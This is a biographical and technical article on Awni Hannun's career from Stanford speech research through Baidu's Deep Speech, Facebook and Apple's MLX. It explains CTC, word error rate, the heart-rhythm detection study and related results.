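# Awni Hannun: from Stanford speech research to Apple's MLX

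## Hannun's career and the records that document it

Awni Hannun is a machine learning researcher from Charleston, South Carolina. At the Chinese search company Baidu, he led work on Deep Speech, a pair of programs that turn speech into text. AI Fund, in *Awni Hannun*, credits the first Deep Speech with popularizing "end-to-end" speech recognition, in which a single program learns the whole job from recordings and their transcripts. Hannun is also one of MLX's four original authors. Apple released MLX in December 2023 as software for training and running AI models on its own chips, and it lets people run large models on computers they own. In Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), engineers ran a language model with 816 billion adjustable numbers on four Mac desktops, and it produced more than 36 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Hugging Face (2026),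 a company that hosts AI models for download, called MLX "a central piece" of the software for AI on people's own machines.

Hannun summarizes his career in three sentences on his Stanford home page but gives no dates. He writes that he is a research scientist in Apple's Machine Learning Research group, that he previously "spent time at" Zoom, Facebook AI Research and Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, and that he completed a doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Andrew Ng. The years come from other records, mainly a fellowship page, two talk notices and a list of papers, and these cover the first half of his career much better than the second.

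### Dartmouth, Stanford, Baidu and Stanford again

Hannun's first degree was a B.A. in mathematics from Dartmouth College. A 2017 NVIDIA page about the Stanford students who held its fellowships lists the degree but not its year. The date he started at Stanford is also uncertain. The earliest entries in his *Publications and Preprints* are two workshop papers from 2013, both with Ng and Andrew Maas, so he was working with Ng by then. Two more papers with Ng and Maas followed in June and August 2014. All four are about speech recognition.

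The next entry is the first Deep Speech paper, from December 2014. Hannun is the first of its eleven authors, and Ng is the only coauthor who had also appeared on Hannun's earlier papers. The change in coauthors fits the dates on NVIDIA's fellowship page, which lists Hannun at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab from 2014 to 2016. Ng's presence makes the move look less like a break, since he was Hannun's adviser at Stanford and, according to AI Fund, worked with him on Deep Speech at Baidu.

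Hannun went to Baidu before finishing his doctorate. The notice for *Deep Speech* (2015), a talk he gave at Stanford's computer systems colloquium on 4 February 2015, describes him as a research scientist at Baidu who had previously been "studying towards his PhD". The same wording accompanied his 5 June talk, *Deep Speech, a Deep Learning based speech recognition system* (2015). He did his best-known speech work as a doctoral student away from his university, although his home page alone could give the impression that he finished the degree before taking the jobs.

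Hannun clearly had a leading role in that work, but he was part of a large team. Descriptions of his role differ slightly. He wrote that he led the Deep Speech projects, while NVIDIA called him "a technical leader" of both the English and Mandarin systems, which allows for other leaders. The credits fit NVIDIA's wording better, since the first paper has eleven names and Hannun credits the second to SVAIL, the initials of the whole lab.

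By 2017 Hannun was back at work on his doctorate. NVIDIA described him that year as a doctoral candidate who had recently begun to look at uses of machine learning in medicine, which fits a 2017 paper he wrote with Ng and others on detecting irregular heart rhythms. He also wrote an explanation of CTC, the training method behind much end-to-end speech recognition, for the online journal *Distill*. He finished the doctorate in 2018 with a thesis titled *Transcribing Real-valued Sequences with Deep Neural Networks*. The title fits his work on both speech and heart rhythms, since each involves turning a long series of measurements into a short string of labels, such as letters or types of rhythm.

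### Facebook, Zoom and AI Fund

There are no fellowship pages or talk notices after 2018, so more of the evidence comes from Hannun's papers. His list of papers has 33 entries, 19 of them from 2019 to 2021. Two of the 19 continue the heart research with Ng. The other 17 are about speech recognition or data privacy and have new co-authors, mainly Ronan Collobert, Gabriel Synnaeve and Laurens van der Maaten. They closely match AI Fund's summary of his time at Facebook, which covers speech and audio, learning from partly labeled data, and methods for protecting users' privacy. So he was probably at Facebook AI Research from about 2018 until 2020 or 2021.

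A tighter estimate would be more precise than the evidence supports, because papers come out after the work they describe. A journal article on speech recognition that Hannun wrote with Maas, Ng and others at Stanford is dated 2017, but a version of the same study, with nearly the same authors, came out in June 2014, before his years at Baidu. A paper from 2021 therefore cannot prove where he was working that year.

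The dates of Hannun's time at Zoom are the hardest in his career to establish. AI Fund describes him as a founding member of the video-meeting company's AI research and development group, which he helped to lead, but gives no years. His publication list doesn't help, because it stops in 2021 and, if he wrote papers at Zoom, he did not add them. In 2021 he also put out three solo pieces, which he collects in *Writing*: a tutorial, an essay on the importance of evolution for machine intelligence, and a forecast of speech research up to 2030. This is a guess, but a founding role in a company's development group might well leave less to publish than a post in a research lab.

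AI Fund, a firm founded by Ng, helps start new companies. It presents Hannun as an "AI Fund Fellow" who helps startups develop their technology. The page is undated, but it lists Zoom as his most recent work and omits Apple, so it was probably written after he joined Zoom and before Apple released MLX under his and three other names in December 2023. According to the page, he had applied AI for "more than a decade". Counting from his first listed papers, that would mean 2023 at the earliest, although a firm promoting its own fellow has reason to round up. It is unclear whether the fellowship was a job, a part-time advisory post or something he did between jobs. Hannun leaves AI Fund off his home page, which suggests that he did not consider it one of his main employers.

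### Apple and the present position

The exact date Hannun joined Apple is also unknown. He was there by the time MLX was released, and since software of that kind takes months to write, he had very likely joined by the middle of 2023. His home page gives his title as research scientist. While MLX was still in its early test phase, a contributor to the forum thread *New ML framework from Apple called MLX* described him as the project lead, working with three other Apple engineers. A forum post is weak evidence for a job title, but the total of four people matches the number of original MLX authors.

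In June 2025 Apple narrowly averted an "exodus" of the MLX team, according to AppleInsider's *Apple faces AI talent turmoil as senior Siri researcher departs*, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. MacTech's *Tom Gunter, one of Apple's senior large language model researchers, has left* (2025) reported that the engineers threatened to quit and Apple made counteroffers to keep them. MacTech doesn't name the engineers, so Hannun's own intentions are unknown.

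It is unclear whether Hannun still works at Apple in December 2026. The best evidence with a date is his Hugging Face user profile, *Awni Hannun*, as it stood in June 2026. It shows Apple next to his user name and again among ten organizations. But the ten also include Qwen and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of AI models, and their presence does not imply that he worked for them. People join such groups to share files and may stay listed long after a job has ended.

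The profile shows that he was still active around MLX. In about February 2026 he updated a compressed copy of a MiniMax model for MLX users. The profile also lists him as an author of Hugging Face's *The PR you would have opened yourself*, a 16 April 2026 article on using AI agents to adapt new language models for MLX. The article closes with warm thanks to Apple for making MLX open source. It would be odd for an Apple employee to sign this, but it doesn't establish that he had left Apple, because most of the article is written from the point of view of Hugging Face's own staff, and the thanks are probably theirs. A dated announcement from Hannun or an employer would settle whether he had left by then.

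### Neural networks and the older way of recognizing speech

Nearly everything Hannun has worked on involves neural networks. A neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic a great many times. Its input is a list of numbers, for example the strength of each band of pitch in a hundredth of a second of sound. In the most basic kind of network, each layer does this:

$$y = \max(0,\ Wx + b)$$

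Here $x$ is the input and $W$ is a grid of weights, the numbers that determine how much each input counts towards each output. A second set of adjustable numbers, $b$, shifts the results up or down, and the $\max$ replaces anything negative with zero. Without that last step, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer, because multiplying by two grids in a row has the same effect as multiplying by a single combined grid. Engineers call the step a rectifier, and one of Hannun's two papers from 2013 is about rectifiers in speech recognition. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and the last layer produces probabilities, such as one for each possible speech sound.

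Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They start out random, and training improves them. The program takes an example with a known answer and makes a prediction, and a formula scores how bad the prediction was. A common score is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If $p$ is close to 1 the penalty is close to zero, and if the network was confident of something else the penalty is large. Calculus then shows how $L$ would change if any one weight $w$ rose slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $L$:

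$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The process then repeats with the next example. With enough examples and steps, the network also gets better at recordings it wasn't trained on, which is the goal of training.

When Hannun began, neural networks were only one component of a speech recognizer. Engineers built the rest separately. An *acoustic model* took each short slice of sound and estimated how well it fitted each of the basic sounds of the language. A *pronunciation dictionary*, largely the work of human experts, spelled out every word in those sounds. A *language model*, which had learned from large amounts of text, estimated how likely a given string of words was in the first place. The recognizer then searched for the sentence $s$ that best explained the audio $a$:

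$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s\ P(a \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The acoustic model and the dictionary together supply the first factor, the probability of hearing this audio if someone had spoken this sentence. The language model supplies the second. The dictionary gives "turn right" and "turn write" the same sounds, so only the second factor can distinguish them. Speakers also stretch and shorten their sounds, and the hidden Markov model, a tool from probability theory, handled this by allowing each sound to last for any number of slices. In the notice for his February 2015 talk, Hannun counted the hidden Markov model among the field's "rare breakthroughs".

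This arrangement worked but was awkward to improve. Each part was trained and evaluated separately, so a better acoustic model did not always produce better transcripts. Collecting more recordings did not correct mistakes in the dictionary, and a new language needed a new dictionary. Two of Hannun's four Stanford papers from 2013 and 2014 have "acoustic model" in their titles and describe attempts to improve one part of this older design, whereas Deep Speech removed most of the design.

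To compare recognizers, researchers use the word error rate. They line up the program's transcript with a correct one, count the fewest changes that would turn one into the other, and divide by the length of the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a speaker says "turn right at the next corner" and the program writes "turn write at next corner now". One word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra, so the rate is 3/6, or 50 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if the program adds enough extra words. The measure is crude in that a missing "not" counts the same as a missing "the". The rate also depends heavily on the recordings. A rate of 10 percent might be poor for someone reading aloud in a quiet room and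 excellent for a conversation in a noisy car, so two rates are comparable only when they come from the same test.

### Array frameworks and open-weight models

The formula for a layer is one line long, but running it quickly is a serious engineering problem. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for every slice of sound, and training repeats them for every example and also computes derivatives. An array framework is software that handles this work. A researcher can write "multiply these two arrays", where an array is a grid of numbers, and the framework spreads the work over the chip. Frameworks for machine learning, such as MLX, usually work out the derivatives too, so researchers don't have to redo the calculus by hand after changing a network. MLX's developers name NumPy, PyTorch, Jax and ArrayFire as inspiration on the package's page at PyPI, the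 public catalog of Python software.

A trained network consists of its weights and a description of how its layers fit together. Some companies keep the weights of their language models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, since the developer may still keep the training data and the training program private. The hardware requirements can also be high. Muse Spark Open, the open-weight model that Apple's engineers ran in October 2026, has 816 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill more than 1.6 terabytes of memory.

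## Speech recognition experiments at Stanford and Baidu

In his first speech experiments, Hannun kept the older kind of recognizer and tried to improve its acoustic model. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) tried a rectifier between layers instead of the smooth S-shaped function more common in speech networks. On Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of recorded phone calls, the change lowered the word error rate by about two percentage points.

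### What larger acoustic models gained

The next step was to make the network bigger. Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014), including Hannun and the Stanford linguist Dan Jurafsky, trained networks with 36, 100 and 200 million weights on the same 300 hours of speech for *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. On recordings from the training set, the error rate fell from 17.5 percent with the smallest network to 11.6 percent with the largest. On new recordings it barely changed (21.2, 20.8 and 20.9 percent), which showed that the extra weights had mostly helped the network memorize the training set.

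Larger networks helped somewhat more when there was more data. With about 2,100 hours of calls, going from 36 to 400 million weights lowered the error rate from 20.6 to 19.1 percent, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. Depth mattered more than size. At 36 million weights, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had an error rate of 25.8 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for three layers and 20.6 percent for five. Seven layers gave no further improvement.

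The study also exposed a weakness in the training labels. Training an acoustic model requires a label for the sound in each slice of audio, but nobody labels hundreds of hours of speech by hand at that level of detail. The Stanford group used an older recognizer to estimate the labels from the transcripts, and the new networks learned some of its mistakes. When the group redid the labels with a partly trained network, 16.4 percent of them changed, and the final error rate fell by about half a point.

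### How CTC works

CTC makes those labels unnecessary. Alex Graves and colleagues published the method in 2006, and Hannun (2017) wrote a detailed tutorial on it, *Sequence Modeling With CTC*. Aligning speech with its transcript is difficult because three seconds of speech might come to 300 slices, or frames, and the transcript to 40 letters, and nobody knows which frames belong to which letter. A fixed rule such as ten frames per letter fails because people speak at different speeds.

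In CTC the network gives a probability to every letter at every frame, and also to one extra symbol, the blank, which stands for no letter at all. Choosing one symbol per frame gives a path. Two rules turn a path into text:

1. Merge any symbol that repeats in neighboring frames.
2. Remove the blanks.

The order matters. A path for "hello" needs a blank between the two l's, because otherwise the first rule would merge them and leave "helo". The probability of a transcript $Y$ for the audio $X$ is the sum over all paths that collapse to it:

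$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \to Y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(a_t \mid X)$$

Here $A$ is a path, $a_t$ is its symbol at frame $t$, and $T$ is the number of frames. The product multiplies the probabilities along one path.

Take three frames, each with probability 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for blank. There are eight paths (a dash marks a blank):

| Path | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a a | 0.216 | a |
| a a – | 0.144 | a |
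| – a a | 0.144 | a |
| a – – | 0.096 | a |
| – a – | 0.096 | a |
| – – a | 0.096 | a |
| a – a | 0.144 | aa |
| – – – | 0.064 | (none) |

Six of the paths collapse to "a", with a total probability of 0.792. If the correct transcript is "a", the training penalty is $-\log 0.792$, or about 0.23. If it is "aa", the penalty is about 1.94, and training would push the network towards a blank in the middle frame, since the only path that gives "aa" has a blank there.

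Listing every path is impractical for real speech. With 100 frames and a 50-letter transcript, there are almost $10^{40}$ of them. CTC instead groups the paths that have produced the same text so far and end the same way, and keeps one running total for each group. After two frames of the example, the paths for "a" have a total of 0.6 if they end in "a" and 0.24 if they end in a blank, and the all-blank path has 0.16. If the third frame is "a", the 0.24 group becomes "aa", with probability 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, and the other two groups give "a", with probability (0.6 + 0.16) × 0.6 = 0.456. If the third frame is a blank, the two groups that already gave "a" still do, which adds (0.6 + 0.24) × 0.4 = 0.336. The sum for "a" is again 0.792, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the recording times the length of the transcript.

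One limit of CTC is that it treats the symbols as independent of each other once the audio is known. Both "triple A" and "AAA" are reasonable transcripts of someone saying "triple A", but a CTC network that has chosen "A" as its first letter can't use that choice to make a second "A" more likely. The text must also follow the order of the audio and can't have more symbols than there are frames, which suits speech but not translation, where word order changes. The tutorial also shows that CTC is a special case of the older hidden Markov model, with the blank as one of its states.

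### A recognizer without the older pipeline

Graves and Navdeep Jaitly had already trained a CTC network to write letters directly from audio, but to get accurate words they used it to re-rank candidate sentences from a conventional recognizer. In *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs* (2014), Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues removed the conventional recognizer. "First-pass" means that their program produced its text without candidates from another recognizer.

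Their network had five hidden layers, and the middle one was recurrent, which means that it used its own results from neighboring frames as well as the current input. It ran in both directions:

$$h_t^{(f)} = g(W x_t + W_f h_{t-1}^{(f)} + b), \qquad h_t^{(b)} = g(W x_t + W_b h_{t+1}^{(b)} + b)$$

In these formulas $x_t$ is the output of the layer below at frame $t$, and $g$ is a rectifier with a ceiling of 20, which stops the numbers from growing out of control. The layer passes on the sum of the forward part $h^{(f)}$ and the backward part $h^{(b)}$, so each prediction can draw on the whole recording. The character error rate was 22.3 percent without recurrence, 13.5 percent with forward recurrence, and 10.7 percent with recurrence in both directions.

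The most likely path does not always give the most likely text. If the numbers in the example above are swapped, so that each frame has 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for blank, the most likely path is three blanks, which gives no text, although the paths for "a" add up to 0.688. Hannun and colleagues therefore searched over partial texts instead of paths. Their program kept the 200 most promising partial texts at each frame, with separate totals for each text's paths ending in a blank and those ending in a letter. Whenever a partial text completed a word, the program multiplied in a language model's probability for that word.

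They trained the network on 81 hours of people reading *Wall Street Journal* articles aloud. Without a language model, it got 10 percent of characters wrong, but its word error rate was 35.8 percent because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Restricting the output to a list of 20,000 words lowered the word error rate to 24.4 percent, and a language model that used pairs of words lowered it to 14.1 percent. The best conventional recognizers still did better on this material, but the experiment showed that speech recognition could work without the pipeline.

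### Deep Speech

At Baidu, Hannun and ten coauthors rebuilt this kind of recognizer on a much larger scale. The first Deep Speech network again had five hidden layers. The lowest took in one frame together with several on each side, the fourth was recurrent in both directions, and the output was a probability for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and the blank. The team used only one recurrent layer and avoided LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent design, because recurrent steps have to run one after another and any extra arithmetic in them slows the whole network.

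To train faster, the team spread the work over several graphics processors. Each processor handled its own batch of recordings, and the team combined the resulting corrections to the model's weights. This helped with two to four processors, but beyond that, larger batches brought little benefit. The team also cut each recording in half. One processor ran the forward recurrence over the first half while another ran the backward recurrence over the second. At the midpoint they exchanged results, and each ran the other recurrence over its own half. A full pass through 2,300 hours of phone calls took just a few hours.

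The complete training set had more than 7,000 hours of speech, 5,000 of them recorded by Baidu from 9,600 people reading aloud. Transcribed speech is impractical to collect in noisy places, so the team added noise to clean recordings. They made this noise by layering many short clips from public videos, because a network might learn to recognize and subtract a repeated soundtrack. They discarded clips whose mix of pitches differed too much from that of real background noise. People also change their voices when they talk over noise, so Baidu played loud noise through some speakers' headphones while they read.

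To test the method, the team trained one network on 5,000 hours of unaltered speech and another on the same speech plus noise. Their error rates were similar on 100 clean test recordings (9.2 and 9.0 percent). On 100 noisy recordings, training with noise cut the error rate from 28.7 to 22.6 percent.

Deep Speech had no pronunciation dictionary, but it did keep a separate language model. The network alone produced spellings such as "bostin", and it turned "are there any tickets" into "arther n tickets". To correct these, the program looked for the text $c$ with the highest score:

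$$Q(c) = \log P(c \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{lm}}(c) + \beta\,\text{words}(c)$$

The first term comes from the CTC network and the second from the language model, which the team trained on 220 million phrases of web text for the noisy-speech test. The third offsets the language model's bias toward short sentences. The team chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by testing values on separate recordings. Because of these additions, the term "end-to-end" fits the conversion of sound to letters better than the complete system.

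On the full Switchboard test of phone conversations, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0 percent, against 18.4 for the best earlier published result. But Deep Speech combined four networks and used 2,300 hours of training calls, while the earlier system used 300. When trained on only those 300 hours, Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9 percent. A fairer comparison is with the Stanford acoustic model from Hannun's earlier work with Maas, which scored 19.9 percent after training on 2,000 hours. Two conventional systems had also reached 10.4 and 11.5 percent on the easier half of the test, where Deep Speech's score works out to nearly 13. The result is good evidence that a simple design could outperform others with enough data, but it gives no reason to prefer that design when data are scarce.

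For noisy speech the team made its own test, with 10 speakers in settings such as a crowded cafeteria and a car in the rain. They scored only the recordings for which every system returned some text:

| System | Clean, 94 recordings | Noisy, 82 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech | 6.56% | 19.06% |
| Google | 6.64% | 30.47% |
| wit.ai | 7.94% | 35.06% |
| Bing | 11.73% | 36.12% |
| Apple Dictation | 14.24% | 43.76% |

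Leaving out failed recordings probably helped the commercial services, since counting a failure as 100 percent error would have raised their error rates. Deep Speech's lead on noisy speech is too large to dismiss, but 82 recordings from 10 people is a small sample, and Baidu designed both the test and the winning system. Deep Speech also averaged six networks here, which might be impractical for a live service with millions of users. On clean speech it did about as well as Google. Two months later, in the notice for his Stanford talk, Hannun still called speech recognition "an unsolved problem" and wrote that people transcribed substantially better than machines.

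### Deep Speech 2

Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) described a larger second system in *Deep Speech 2*. They trained an English version on 11,940 hours of speech and a Mandarin version on 9,400. The best English network had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and about 100 million weights. Networks this deep are hard to train, but two techniques helped. Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range, and "SortaGrad" presents short recordings first during the first pass through the data. Together they lowered the error rate of one nine-layer network from 11.96 to 9.52 percent, mostly through batch normalization.

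The team also measured how the amount of training data affected accuracy. The error rate on a development set was 29.2 percent with 120 hours of speech, 13.8 percent with 1,200 hours, and 8.5 percent with 12,000 hours. Enlarging the network from 38 million to 100 million weights removed about 14 percent of the errors, whereas a similar increase in the Stanford study had removed about 4 percent. The tests and networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that large networks need large collections of speech.

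For Mandarin, the team changed little except the output, which became a choice among about 6,000 characters. They needed no pronunciation dictionary or special treatment of tones. This is probably the best argument for the end-to-end approach in either Deep Speech paper.

Training took three to five days on 8 or 16 graphics processors, instead of the three to six weeks a single one would have needed. In insideHPC's *"Deep Speech" From Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab*, Ng said a sevenfold speedup over the previous year let the lab try ideas more quickly. Part of the speedup came from computing CTC on the graphics processors. Baidu later released its CTC software publicly as Warp-CTC, which Adam Coates, the lab's director, discussed with the events company RE-WORK.

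To compare the system with people, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the English tests. Two workers heard each clip, as often as they liked, and the team counted the better transcript. These are the word error rates in percent:

| Test | Deep Speech | Deep Speech 2 | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 1992 set | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
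| News articles, 1993 set | 6.94 | 4.98 | 8.08 |
| Audiobooks, clearer | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 21.74 | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Non-native European accents | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Noise test, quiet control | 6.30 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
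| Noise test, real noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| Noise test, artificial noise | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

Deep Speech 2 beat the workers on four of the eleven tests, all of which used clear speech. In real noise it made nearly twice as many errors as they did. All eleven tests used people reading aloud, so none compared the system with people on ordinary conversation. The workers were not professional transcribers, and they heard clips of about five seconds with little context. Unlike the workers, the system had practiced on other recordings from the same news and audiobook collections.

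The Mandarin comparison was smaller still. On 100 short voice queries, five people working together got 4.0 percent of characters wrong and the system got 3.7 percent wrong. If the queries averaged ten characters, the difference was about three characters across the whole test. On 250 other queries, one person working alone got 9.7 percent wrong and the system 5.7 percent, but one person's error rate is a poor estimate of how well Mandarin speakers transcribe in general.

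The Mandarin system was at least close to practical use. A network that processes a recording backward from its end cannot start until the speaker stops, so for live service the team used forward-only layers and one extra layer that used a short stretch of later audio. This raised the character error rate only from 5.81 to 6.10 percent. These rates are consistent with the 94 percent accuracy on Mandarin voice queries that NVIDIA reported in *Deep Speech by Baidu Now Recognizes Mandarin*.

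Amodei and colleagues concluded that a single system able to outperform people in most situations was "imminently achievable". By 2017 other groups had reduced the error rate on the easier Switchboard calls to below 6 percent, and some announced human-level performance. Hannun was more cautious in his blog post *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*. He objected that the test consists of 40 phone conversations between native English speakers, and he named accents and noise among the areas that still needed work. His objection applies to Baidu's results too, since Deep Speech 2 mostly trailed the workers on accented and noisy speech.

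All these scores are too old to show how well current recognizers perform, but the ideas have lasted longer. The 2014 Deep Speech network is still an example of CTC in *End-to-end systems 1*, a lecture from the University of Edinburgh's speech recognition course.

### Who led the work

Hannun says he led the Deep Speech projects. Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, says in a speaker biography from his years at Zoom that he "co-led" them, and NVIDIA calls him "a technical leader."

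The author list of the 2014 paper suggests that Hannun had a major role. He is the first author and the contact author. The next eight names are in alphabetical order, and the senior figures, Coates and Ng, come last, so his place at the front was a deliberate credit. The Deep Speech 2 list gives no evidence about his role, because its 34 names are all in alphabetical order. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, is first only for that reason, and Hannun is sixteenth. Amodei was not an author of the first paper but is thanked in it for helpful conversations.

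Much of the achievement was also engineering that others were well placed to do. Bryan Catanzaro, who co-wrote both papers, had come from NVIDIA. He told TWIML AI that his work there led to cuDNN, a library for running neural networks on graphics processors. The first Deep Speech used cuDNN in its lowest layer. It is probably fairest to say that Hannun co-led the two projects, with the clearest evidence of personal leadership on the first.

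## Research on heart rhythms, speech and privacy, 2017–2021

Back at Stanford, Hannun worked on long electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings, which trace the heart's electrical activity. He worked mainly with Pranav Rajpurkar, a graduate student and co-lead author, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists develop an algorithm that diagnoses heart arrhythmias*. The recordings came from iRhythm, a San Francisco company whose patients wear a small chest patch for up to two weeks.

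### A heart-rhythm detector tested against cardiologists

Software for reading ECGs already existed, but it made many mistakes. *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues, 2017) cited a study in which the computer was right only about half the time when it reported a rhythm other than the normal one. Like the older speech recognizers, much of this software measured features of the wave that experts had chosen. It then classified the rhythm from those measurements. The Stanford team instead trained one network to identify the rhythm directly from the raw signal.

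The patch takes 200 measurements a second, so a 30-second clip is a list of 6,000 numbers. The network processes them with convolutions. A convolutional layer slides a short row of weights, called a filter, along the signal and computes the same weighted sum at every position:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{15} w_j\, x_{t+j}$$

A filter that responds to a certain bump in the heartbeat responds to it anywhere in the clip. The network has 33 layers of these filters and an output layer. It halves the number of positions eight times, so it makes one prediction for every 256 measurements, or 23 per clip. Shortcuts that add a block's input to its output made it possible to train a network this deep.

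The heart-rhythm model kept Deep Speech's batch normalization, end-to-end approach and reliance on a very large labeled dataset, but not its recurrent layers or CTC. The team tried recurrent layers and dropped them because they were much slower and no more accurate. The team did not need CTC because technicians had marked where each rhythm started and stopped, so training could penalize each prediction separately.

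The 2017 preprint used 14 classes and 64,121 recordings from 29,163 patients. Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained their model on 91,232 recordings from 53,549 patients for the journal version, *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms* (*Nature Medicine*, 2019). They merged some rhythms with similar clinical consequences, which left ten arrhythmias, the normal "sinus" rhythm and noise.

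For the test they took one clip from each of 328 other patients. Nine cardiologists formed three committees of three, and each committee discussed a third of the clips and agreed on the labels. The six cardiologists outside the committee then labeled each clip alone. The main score, F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of the reader's findings that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases that the reader finds):

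$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the scores for naming the rhythms present anywhere in a clip, with the committee's labels as the right answers:

| Rhythm | Network | Average cardiologist |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 classes, weighted by frequency | 0.837 | 0.780 |
| Atrial fibrillation and flutter | 0.831 | 0.686 |
| Atrioventricular block | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 0.693 | 0.564 |
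| Sinus rhythm | 0.933 | 0.910 |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.681 | 0.769 |

Ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes dangerous rhythm from the heart's lower chambers, was the only class in which the network scored lower than the cardiologists. It found 94.1 percent of the true cases, against their 78.4 percent, but raised too many false alarms. The team reviewed 16 of these and argued that seven were borderline, with heart rates at or above the 100 beats a minute that separate this rhythm from a slower one. Relabeling the seven raises the network's score to 0.82. The ambiguity seems real, but a score raised by changing labels after seeing the network's mistakes is weak evidence that the network was better.

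"Cardiologist-level" here means only that the network agreed with a committee more often than a single cardiologist did, on half a minute of signal from one lead and with no patient history. The individual cardiologists agreed with each other only 72.8 percent of the time, so some of the reference labels are probably debatable. The F1 scores have no confidence intervals, and the 328 clips cover 12 classes, so there are few examples of the rarer ones.

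The team also chose clips so that rare rhythms would appear often, which makes the scores a poor guide to ordinary use. With its threshold set to the cardiologists' average, the network wrongly flagged ventricular tachycardia in about 0.4 percent of intervals. Two weeks of recording contain roughly 945,000 intervals, so one patient would generate nearly 3,800 false flags at that rate. The real number might well be lower, since the test clips were full of easily confused rhythms, but Hannun and colleagues warned of "non-trivial" false positives on long recordings.

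The study was retrospective. The patients had worn their patches between 2013 and 2017, and the network played no part in their treatment. The study therefore could not show whether doctors using the network would treat patients sooner, or whether those patients would live longer, and the authors called for clinical trials. iRhythm paid for the labeling and employed two of the authors, although the paper states that the analysis was independent of the company.

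In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025) tested a different AI model on complete recordings from 14,606 patients, averaging 14 days each. The model missed a critical arrhythmia in 3.2 patients per 1,000, compared with 44.3 per 1,000 for technicians. It gave more false alarms, about 12 per 1,000 days of recording compared with 5 for technicians. Ventricular tachycardia was again a weak point, and cardiologists confirmed only 27 percent of the longer episodes the model reported. The study is much better evidence about ordinary recordings than the Stanford test, but it still measures accuracy and not patients' health.

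Hannun's network, or a descendant of it, seems to have come into clinical use. The protocol for a randomized screening trial, *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, lists the same training size and scores for iRhythm's government-cleared algorithm as the 2019 study reported for the network. The product covers 13 arrhythmias instead of ten, so it cannot be exactly the same network. Technicians reviewed its findings. In August 2026, *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* still described independent prospective testing of the 2019 result as limited.

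### Speech research at Facebook

Ronan Collobert and Gabriel Synnaeve each appear on seven of Hannun's speech papers from Facebook. Their first with him, *wav2letter++* (Pratap, Hannun and colleagues, 2018), presented a speech recognition toolkit written entirely in C++ on top of ArrayFire, one of the frameworks that later inspired MLX. In some cases it trained networks more than twice as fast as the other open-source toolkits tested. For networks with 100 million weights, training sped up in proportion to the number of graphics processors, up to the 64 tested. The preprint's subtitle called it "the fastest" open-source system, while Hannun's list of publications gives the conference version as "a fast" one.

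The next paper made the network itself cheaper. Hannun, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition with Time-Depth Separable Convolutions*, used a network that writes its transcript one piece at a time and takes account of what it has already written, which a CTC network can't do. Their saving came from splitting each convolution in two. Suppose a layer has 800 numbers for each moment, arranged as 80 rows of 10, and its filters span 21 moments. An ordinary convolution connects all 800 inputs to all 800 outputs at each of the 21 steps:

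$$21 \times 800^2 \approx 13.4 \text{ million weights}$$

A time-depth separable block first looks across time, using one small filter set for all 80 rows, and then mixes the 800 numbers within each moment through two ordinary layers:

$$21 \times 10^2 + 2 \times 800^2 \approx 1.3 \text{ million weights}$$

The block covers the same stretch of audio with about a tenth of the weights. On the noisier test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the system reduced the word error rate by more than 22 percent relative to the best earlier result from this type of recognizer. The system also used a new convolutional language model, so the improvement did not come from the blocks alone. Other researchers tested the same design on children's voices in *End-to-End Neural Systems for Automatic Children Speech Recognition* (2021).

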